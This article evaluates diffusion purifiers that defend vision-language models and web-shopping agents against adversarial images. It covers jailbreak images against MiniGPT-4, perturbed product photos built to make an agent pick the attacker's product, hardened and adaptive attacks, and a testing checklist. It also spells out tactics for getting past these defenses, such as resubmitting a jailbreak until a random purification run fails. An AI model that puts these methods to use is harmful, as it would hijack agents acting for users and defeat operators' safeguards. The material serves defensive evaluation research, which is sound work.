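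Zhang and colleagues also tested DiffPure on their images that steer the tone of MiniGPT-4's answers. It worked about as well as JPEG compression against the ordinary attack. Their visible patch, which had survived JPEG, produced only 25% positive and 18% negative answers behind DiffPure, compared with 18% and 16% for clean images. They nevertheless say that the patch gets around all the defenses they tested. They didn't compute the patch through the purifier, so these results are weak evidence of how well an attack computed that way would work.

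PureProof's success doesn't show whether a jailbreak would survive purification. Its targets are ordinary scenes that a diffusion model can generate. Once a noisy picture starts to resemble a bathroom sink, the denoiser may help complete the sink. The standard jailbreak image doesn't depict anything that corresponds to its effect, so the denoiser may be less likely to preserve the pattern.

Jailbreakers have freedoms that PureProof's attacker lacks. They usually submit the image themselves, so they don't have to hide the perturbation and can ignore the limit on its size. They can reuse one image with many requests and submit it repeatedly until one of the purifier's random runs fails to remove the attack. They also succeed with any answer that fulfills the request, not just one exact answer.

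Computing time is probably not what has prevented such a test. The standard jailbreak image takes 5,000 updates. Zhang and colleagues' attack took about 6.3 seconds per update on MiniGPT-4, and computing gradients through every denoising step would add about 45 seconds to each update if the DiffAttack timing carried over. At that rate, one jailbreak image would take about three days on one graphics processor, or about 11 hours with PureProof's single-step estimate. The timings come from different experiments, so the real figures could differ severalfold, but a small research group could still run the test.

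## A complete evaluation on web pages and text-heavy photographs

Most tests of purifiers measure only part of what an operator needs to know. AgenticPure, an evaluation protocol that Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, measures how much purification degrades performance on clean images, how long it takes, and how well it withstands grey-box and adaptive attackers, all on similar inputs. It is also the first test of diffusion purifiers in front of an agent that reads web pages. Seip and Hein had dismissed such purifiers for this use because nobody had tested them on screenshots and because they would delay every step the agent takes.

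### The tasks and the attacks

The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model's vision encoder accepts images at their original resolution and produces more tokens for larger ones.

In the web-shop task, the agent sees a 960 × 540 page with five product cards and a search box that names one of the products. Each card has a 176 × 176 photo above a product number, a price and a rating, and the agent has to give the named product's number. Its choice depends almost entirely on the photo of the right product. Accuracy fell to 21%, about chance, when Lin and colleagues blanked that photo, but was 93.5% when they blanked a wrong product's photo. In the other task, the agent answers TextVQA questions about words in photographs.

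The main attacker is grey-box and has the VLM's weights. On TextVQA, the perturbation covers the whole photograph, with a budget of 8/255. On a web page, it covers the photo of one wrong product, with a budget of 64/255, and is meant to make the agent choose that product.

Shops usually process a seller's photo before displaying it. To imitate this, Lin and colleagues shrink the photo to half its width and height, compress it with JPEG at quality 75 and enlarge it again. Smooth, low-frequency perturbations made the undefended agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of 60 pages without this processing, but on only 2 with it. So Lin and colleagues also made hardened perturbations, optimized to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. These succeeded on 37 pages without the processing and 31 with it.

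Each web page has eight perturbations, five smooth and three hardened, and each defense gets the score from the one that harms it most.

### Resizing against tiling

The diffusion model in these tests accepts only 256 × 256 images. The original program for Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to the areas the target model attends to most, resizes every input to that size. This cuts a 960 × 540 page from 518,400 pixels to 65,536, a loss of about seven-eighths. A product photo shrinks to about 47 × 83 pixels, and a letter 12 pixels wide shrinks to about 3. Enlarging the image afterward can't restore the lost detail.

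Lin and colleagues instead cut the image at native resolution into overlapping 256 × 256 tiles, starting every 224 pixels, then purify each tile and blend them together. The table shows the drop in performance on clean images, in percentage points. The held-out columns use separate questions and pages.

| Purifier | TextVQA | TextVQA, held-out | Web shop | Web shop, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
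| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, resized | 35.7 | 41.5 | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps, tiled | 4.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps, tiled | 11.4 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| SSNI, tiled | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| DiffCAP, tiled | −0.8 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Part of the difference between 35.7 and 4.0 comes from the number of draws, because the tiled purifier combined 20 and the resized one only 8. Averaged over four single draws, the tiled version lost 10.8 points, so resizing accounts for about 25 points or more.

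The small drop in score from tiling also didn't carry over to another model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, resizing lowered the TextVQA score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than tiling, so the tiled four-step purifier lowered it by about 26 points. SSNI and DiffCAP lowered it by 2.1 and 0.1. An operator should measure the drop on clean images again after changing the VLM, even within one family of models.

Heavy overlap between tiles lowered robust accuracy on attacked web pages. Accuracy was 74.2% when a tile started every 128 pixels, which put most pixels in four tiles, and 85.0% to 87.5% for layouts with little or no overlap. Blending several random reconstructions of the same pixels may cancel some of the changes that disrupt the perturbation.

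### Turning several draws into one answer

Because the agent may answer differently on each draw, a defense that uses several draws needs a rule for turning them into one result. Lin and colleagues call this rule the readout and compare three:

- **Vote:** return the most common answer.
- **Mean logit:** average the model's raw score for each possible answer over the draws, then choose the answer with the highest average.
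- **Mean score:** grade each draw separately and average the grades, which estimates how well a single draw would do.

Suppose the agent reads a sign correctly on 8 of 20 draws and misreads it differently on each of the other 12. The mean score is 40%, but the vote returns the right answer because no wrong answer appears twice. Voting helps whenever the errors vary like this, as they apparently did on TextVQA.

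The readout also explains why the 200-step version appears to lose much more on TextVQA in the table. Its 11.4-point loss is a mean over four draws. With the same readout, the two versions differ by 0.6 points, which is well within the margin of error.

For each task, Lin and colleagues give every defense the readout with the best accuracy on clean development inputs, so the tester can't choose a readout after seeing which one makes the attack look weakest. This also means that the reported loss of accuracy on clean inputs applies only if the operator uses the same number of draws.

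### Counting the tiles

The figure of 15 tiles for a 960 × 540 page comes from this formula, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

( ⌈(960 − 256)/224⌉ + 1 ) × ( ⌈(540 − 256)/224⌉ + 1 ) = 5 × 3 = 15

The denoising network therefore runs 60 times per draw with four steps and 3,000 times with 200 steps, which is why the measured times were 1.05 and 45.57 seconds.

The web-shop readout uses four draws, so one page takes about 4 seconds with the 4-step purifier and 3 minutes with the 200-step one. An agent that visits ten pages would wait 42 seconds with the former or half an hour with the latter. The extra steps brought no measurable gain: on pages with hardened attacks, the agent chose correctly 85.0% of the time after 4 steps and 86.7% after 200. Seip and Hein's objection about delay therefore rules out the 200-step purifier for interactive use, but not necessarily the 4-step one.

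### Comparing defenses at equal clean cost

Almost any transformation can stop an attack if it damages the image enough. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tried adding uniform noise to product images. Noise of up to 8/255 lowered their attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 81.4%. Noise of up to 16/255 lowered it to 45.7%, but also reduced accuracy on clean tasks from 100% to 58.5%. The stronger noise would look like a much better defense if we compared only attack success.

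Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing defenses at equal loss of accuracy on clean images. For each purifier, they set each simple transformation to the strength that loses the most clean accuracy without exceeding the purifier's loss. Four-step Divide-and-Conquer loses 3.0 points on web pages, so it is compared with JPEG at quality 60, rounding to 3 bits per color, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a budget of 64/255. The first two columns of results use 60 pages, and the last uses 273 held-out pages and all eight perturbations.

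| Defense | Clean cost | Hardened attacks | After web processing | Held-out, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 68.3 | 44.0 |
| 3 bits per color | 3.0 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 39.2 |
| Noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8 | 65.8 | 42.7 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 83.2 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | 3.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 85.0 |

Against hardened attacks, Divide-and-Conquer leads the best simple transformation by 45 points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 56. The simple transformations hardly help here. The hardened attacks succeed against the undefended agent on 37 of 60 pages, so it could be right on at most 38.3% of pages.

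Matching settings by how much clean accuracy they lose is imprecise, because 3.0 points is only six pages out of 200. JPEG at quality 90 even appeared to lose slightly more than JPEG at quality 60. But a somewhat different match wouldn't have changed the conclusion. Noise with a standard deviation of 24/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points and left 48.3% accuracy on adversarial images. The best simple setting, regardless of clean accuracy, was JPEG at quality 10, which left 68.3% accuracy on adversarial images and lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

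Whether a simple transformation works as a defense can depend on the attack. Lin and colleagues ran PRAC, the attention attack by Seip and Hein, on their own pages at 8/255, and accuracy was between 95.0% and 96.7% with the JPEG and blur settings from the PRAC paper. With the same settings, accuracy was between 28.3% and 31.7% against the hardened perturbations at 64/255.

Taking the product photos from ImageNet probably favors the diffusion purifiers, because the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that how well a diffusion purifier protects other datasets depends on how closely they resemble its training data. The purifiers' lead could be smaller on real product photos, which are often cut out on a white background.

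### What the attacker prepared for

Lin and colleagues hardened their usual perturbations against JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95. For the TextVQA test, they later added a perturbation hardened against qualities from 10 to 95. The table shows robust accuracy in percent on 126 photographs at 8/255, with standard JPEG as the defense.

| JPEG quality | Hardened on 60 to 95 | With one hardened on 10 to 95 |
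|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.9 | 57.1 |
| 30 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| 50 | 47.9 | 47.1 |

When the attack was prepared only for JPEG qualities of 60 and above, quality 20 looked 19 points better than quality 50. JPEG's rounding steps are about three times as large at quality 20 as at quality 60, so quality 20 can erase changes that such an attack relies on. Preparing the attack for a wider range cut the lead to 10 points. About half of the apparent benefit of heavy compression therefore came from the attacker not expecting it.

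To see how much of JPEG's protection comes from erasing the perturbation, Lin and colleagues counted the frequency coefficients that rounding would return to their clean value. If q is the rounding step, r the distance from the clean coefficient to its rounded value, and d the attacker's change, they count the change as erased when

|d| < q/2 − |r|

If the step is 20 and a clean coefficient is 6 away from its rounded value, rounding erases any change smaller than 4. The share of erased coefficients correlated only weakly with whether the agent answered correctly (rank correlations of 0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 on web pages). This rule undercounts erased coefficients, since rounding can also erase larger changes toward the rounded value. Even so, the weak correlation suggests that JPEG also protects the agent by disrupting perturbations it doesn't erase.

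On the same photographs, against the full set of attacks, accuracy was 22.8% with no defense, 60.6% with DiffCAP, 84.7% with SSNI and 87.6% with four-step Divide-and-Conquer. But none of these perturbations was optimized to survive a diffusion model, so the diffusion purifiers benefited from an attacker who didn't know about the defense, as JPEG at quality 20 did in the narrower test.

### A fixed noise level does as well as an estimated one

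Divide-and-Conquer, SSNI and DiffCAP all use the input to decide where to add noise or how much to add. Lin and colleagues compared them with a plain purifier that adds the same noise to every image and removes it in two steps. They measured robust accuracy, in percent, for all eight perturbations on 60 web pages at 64/255.

| Purifier | Clean cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level, t = 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
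| Fixed level, t = 0.175 | 2.5 | 75.0 |
| Fixed level, t = 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| Fixed level, t = 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3 |
| Fixed level, t = 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5 |
| Divide-and-Conquer without its mask | 2.8 | 84.2 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0 |

Removing the mask from Divide-and-Conquer lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. On the 273 held-out pages, the difference was 1.6 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.0. The mask may help slightly, but most of the protection comes from the noise added everywhere.

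SSNI did much worse than a fixed noise level with the same loss of accuracy on clean images. It is meant to add more noise to attacked images, but smooth perturbations raised its estimated level on the attacked photo by only about 0.001, from an average of 0.078. A large, smooth change apparently resembles ordinary shading too closely for the estimator to detect. SSNI beat a fixed level of 0.048, its own average over the attacked pages, by 23 points. Its adjustments therefore help somewhat when the average amount of noise is equal, but operators care more about the comparison at equal lost accuracy.

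Purifying at a fixed level of 0.1 and using DiffCAP each lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point, but the fixed level was right on 51.7% of pages and DiffCAP on 30.0%. Changing DiffCAP's encoder or threshold never raised its score above 35.0%.

Divide-and-Conquer worked even though a median of 91% of the smooth perturbations' energy (the sum of the squared pixel changes) remained in the product photo after four steps. The purifier seems to disrupt the perturbations' effect on the agent without erasing them, which leaves much of each perturbation for an adaptive attacker to exploit.

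### When the attacker knows the purifier

Lin and colleagues' main results are for grey-box attackers, who know the model but not the purifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide from 2019, calls resistance to attackers who don't know the defense an "absolute bare-minimum" and says there is no justification for studying such attackers. That is too strict for a shop page, where a seller may well know which open model an agent uses but not its purifier, although an operator can't count on keeping the purifier secret.

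The adaptive attacker in AgenticPure optimizes the perturbation through the whole defense for 60 updates, averaging over two noise draws per update if the defense is random. The gradients through the diffusion purifiers are exact, and only JPEG needs BPDA. The attacker tries one ordinary and one smooth perturbation per page, and the score also counts the best grey-box perturbation. All values except the number of pages are percentages.

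| Defense | Pages | Grey-box | Adaptive | 95% interval, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 | 1.7 to 16.7 |
| Noise, 16/255 | 60 | 39.6 | 12.1 | 5.0 to 20.0 |
| Fixed level, t = 0.2 | 60 | 85.0 | 50.8 | 38.3 to 63.3 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 60 | 87.5 | 57.5 | 45.0 to 70.0 |
| Stronger Divide-and-Conquer | 60 | 89.2 | 80.8 | 70.8 to 90.0 |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 to 50.0 |
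| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 to 25.0 |

The stronger version of Divide-and-Conquer uses a noise level of 0.3 instead of 0.2 outside the mask. This increases the accuracy lost on clean images from 3.0 to 5.3 points but adds 23 points of accuracy under the adaptive attack. The two versions performed almost equally against grey-box attacks, so an operator who tuned the noise level on those attacks alone would probably have chosen the weaker one.

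In one respect, the test favors the attacker, who optimizes for the exact page, including the photo's position and the products beside it. A real seller can't know these details in advance.

### Why the adaptive scores are upper bounds

Let c(x + δ) be 1 if the agent answers correctly on page x with perturbation δ, and 0 if it doesn't. Robust accuracy is the average over pages of the worst case within the budget, and an attack finds only one candidate for that worst case:

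min over allowed δ of c(x + δ) ≤ c(x + δ_found)

The measured score can therefore be too high if the attack missed a perturbation that works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reports that stronger attacks later break most published defenses. The intervals in the table reflect only the choice of pages, so the true robust accuracy of four-step Divide-and-Conquer could be below 45%, the lower end of its interval, if a better attack exists.

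Du and colleagues show how much the choice of attack and scoring can affect measured accuracy. They attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with exact gradients and 20 draws per update, and accuracy fell to 45.7% when they scored each image on one draw. Under DiffAttack's program, rerun with the same scoring, accuracy was 55.5%. The gap grew when they combined 50 draws per image. Accuracy was then 42.8% under their attack and 61.6% under DiffAttack.

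Lin and colleagues checked their attack on 20 pages by continuing it to 180 updates and adding a restart. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% with four-step Divide-and-Conquer and from 95.0% to 80.0% with the fixed level of 0.2. The attack on the fixed level clearly hadn't converged after 60 updates. The starting scores are also far above the 57.5% and 50.8% in the main test, so the check probably used easier pages or counted fewer perturbations per page. The small drop with Divide-and-Conquer is therefore weak evidence that the main attack on it had converged.

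The other check varied the budget on 10 pages. A working attack should get stronger as the budget grows, and a large enough budget should reduce accuracy to chance, which is 20% here. With Divide-and-Conquer, accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. Accuracy fell overall, as expected, but ten pages are too few to reveal a moderate problem with the gradients. Neither check covered the stronger version of Divide-and-Conquer, whose 80.8% is the best adaptive result in the study.

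The main samples are large enough to support some conclusions. On 60 pages, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish Divide-and-Conquer from JPEG under this attack, but not from the fixed level of 0.2. On 20 pages, each page is worth 5 points, so DiffCAP's fall from 25.0% to 10.0% means that the agent was right on two pages instead of five. That sample is too small to rank DiffCAP against SSNI or JPEG.

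### Small pages, single steps and no jailbreaks

The 960 × 540 test page has about half a million pixels. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide recommends sending screenshots at full resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this makes clicks more accurate. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot needs 45 tiles, three times as many as the test page, and a square image of 10.24 million pixels needs 225. At the measured speed, one four-step draw would take about 3 seconds for the screenshot and 16 for the square image. If the operator knows where the untrusted photos are, purifying only those would save time. It wouldn't preserve much more accuracy, since purifying the product photos alone lowered accuracy on clean pages about as much as purifying the whole page.

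The agent in AgenticPure also makes only one decision per page. This is a reasonable shortcut for evaluating attacks, because an agent that makes a wrong choice usually follows it through to the end of the task. Han and colleagues ran an agent through complete tasks on 13 websites with five VLMs. Their attack redirected the targeted choice in 90.0% of cases, and in 86.9% the agent went on to complete the resulting purchase, booking or selection.

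The errors that purification causes on unattacked pages are harder to estimate for long tasks. If purification causes an error on 3% of pages, independently each time, the chance of at least one such error in ten pages is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. An agent may notice some errors and go back, but a single-step test can't measure how often.

Both VLMs in the study come from the Qwen family, and none of the attacks is a jailbreak. The 85.0% comes from testing whether a model chooses the right product after purification, not whether it refuses harmful requests, so it doesn't show how a purified jailbreak image would affect a chatbot.

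### A checklist for judging a purifier

The following list combines recommendations from the 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with lessons from AgenticPure. The guide warns that a useless defense can pass every item on such a list, so a tester should also consider how the particular purifier could fail.

1. **Define the attacker.** State what the attacker can change, by how much, what they know and how often they can try.
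2. **Establish the baselines.** Measure the undefended model on clean and attacked inputs and the purified model on clean ones. If the attack doesn't work without the purifier, the test can't show that the purifier works.
3. **Use realistic inputs.** Keep the resolution the model will receive in use, and include the smallest text or objects it has to recognize.
4. **Fix the readout first.** Choose the number of draws and the rule for combining them before running any attack, and report the time for all the draws together.
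5. **Compare at equal clean cost.** Include JPEG, noise and reduced bit depth. If the purifier adjusts its noise to the input, include a fixed noise level as well.
6. **Harden the attack.** Optimize it for a wider range of processing than the defense uses, so that the result doesn't depend on the attacker guessing wrong.
7. **Attack the whole defense.** Use exact gradients where possible, and score the finished image on the real purifier with fresh draws.
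8. **Test the attack itself.** Double the updates and draws until accuracy stops falling. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches the level of guessing. Attacks without gradients should do worse than attacks with them, and if they do better, the gradients are probably faulty.
9. **Report the uncertainty.** Give the number of inputs and an interval for each score, confirm the main result on inputs that played no part in choosing the settings, and release the code so that others can try stronger attacks.
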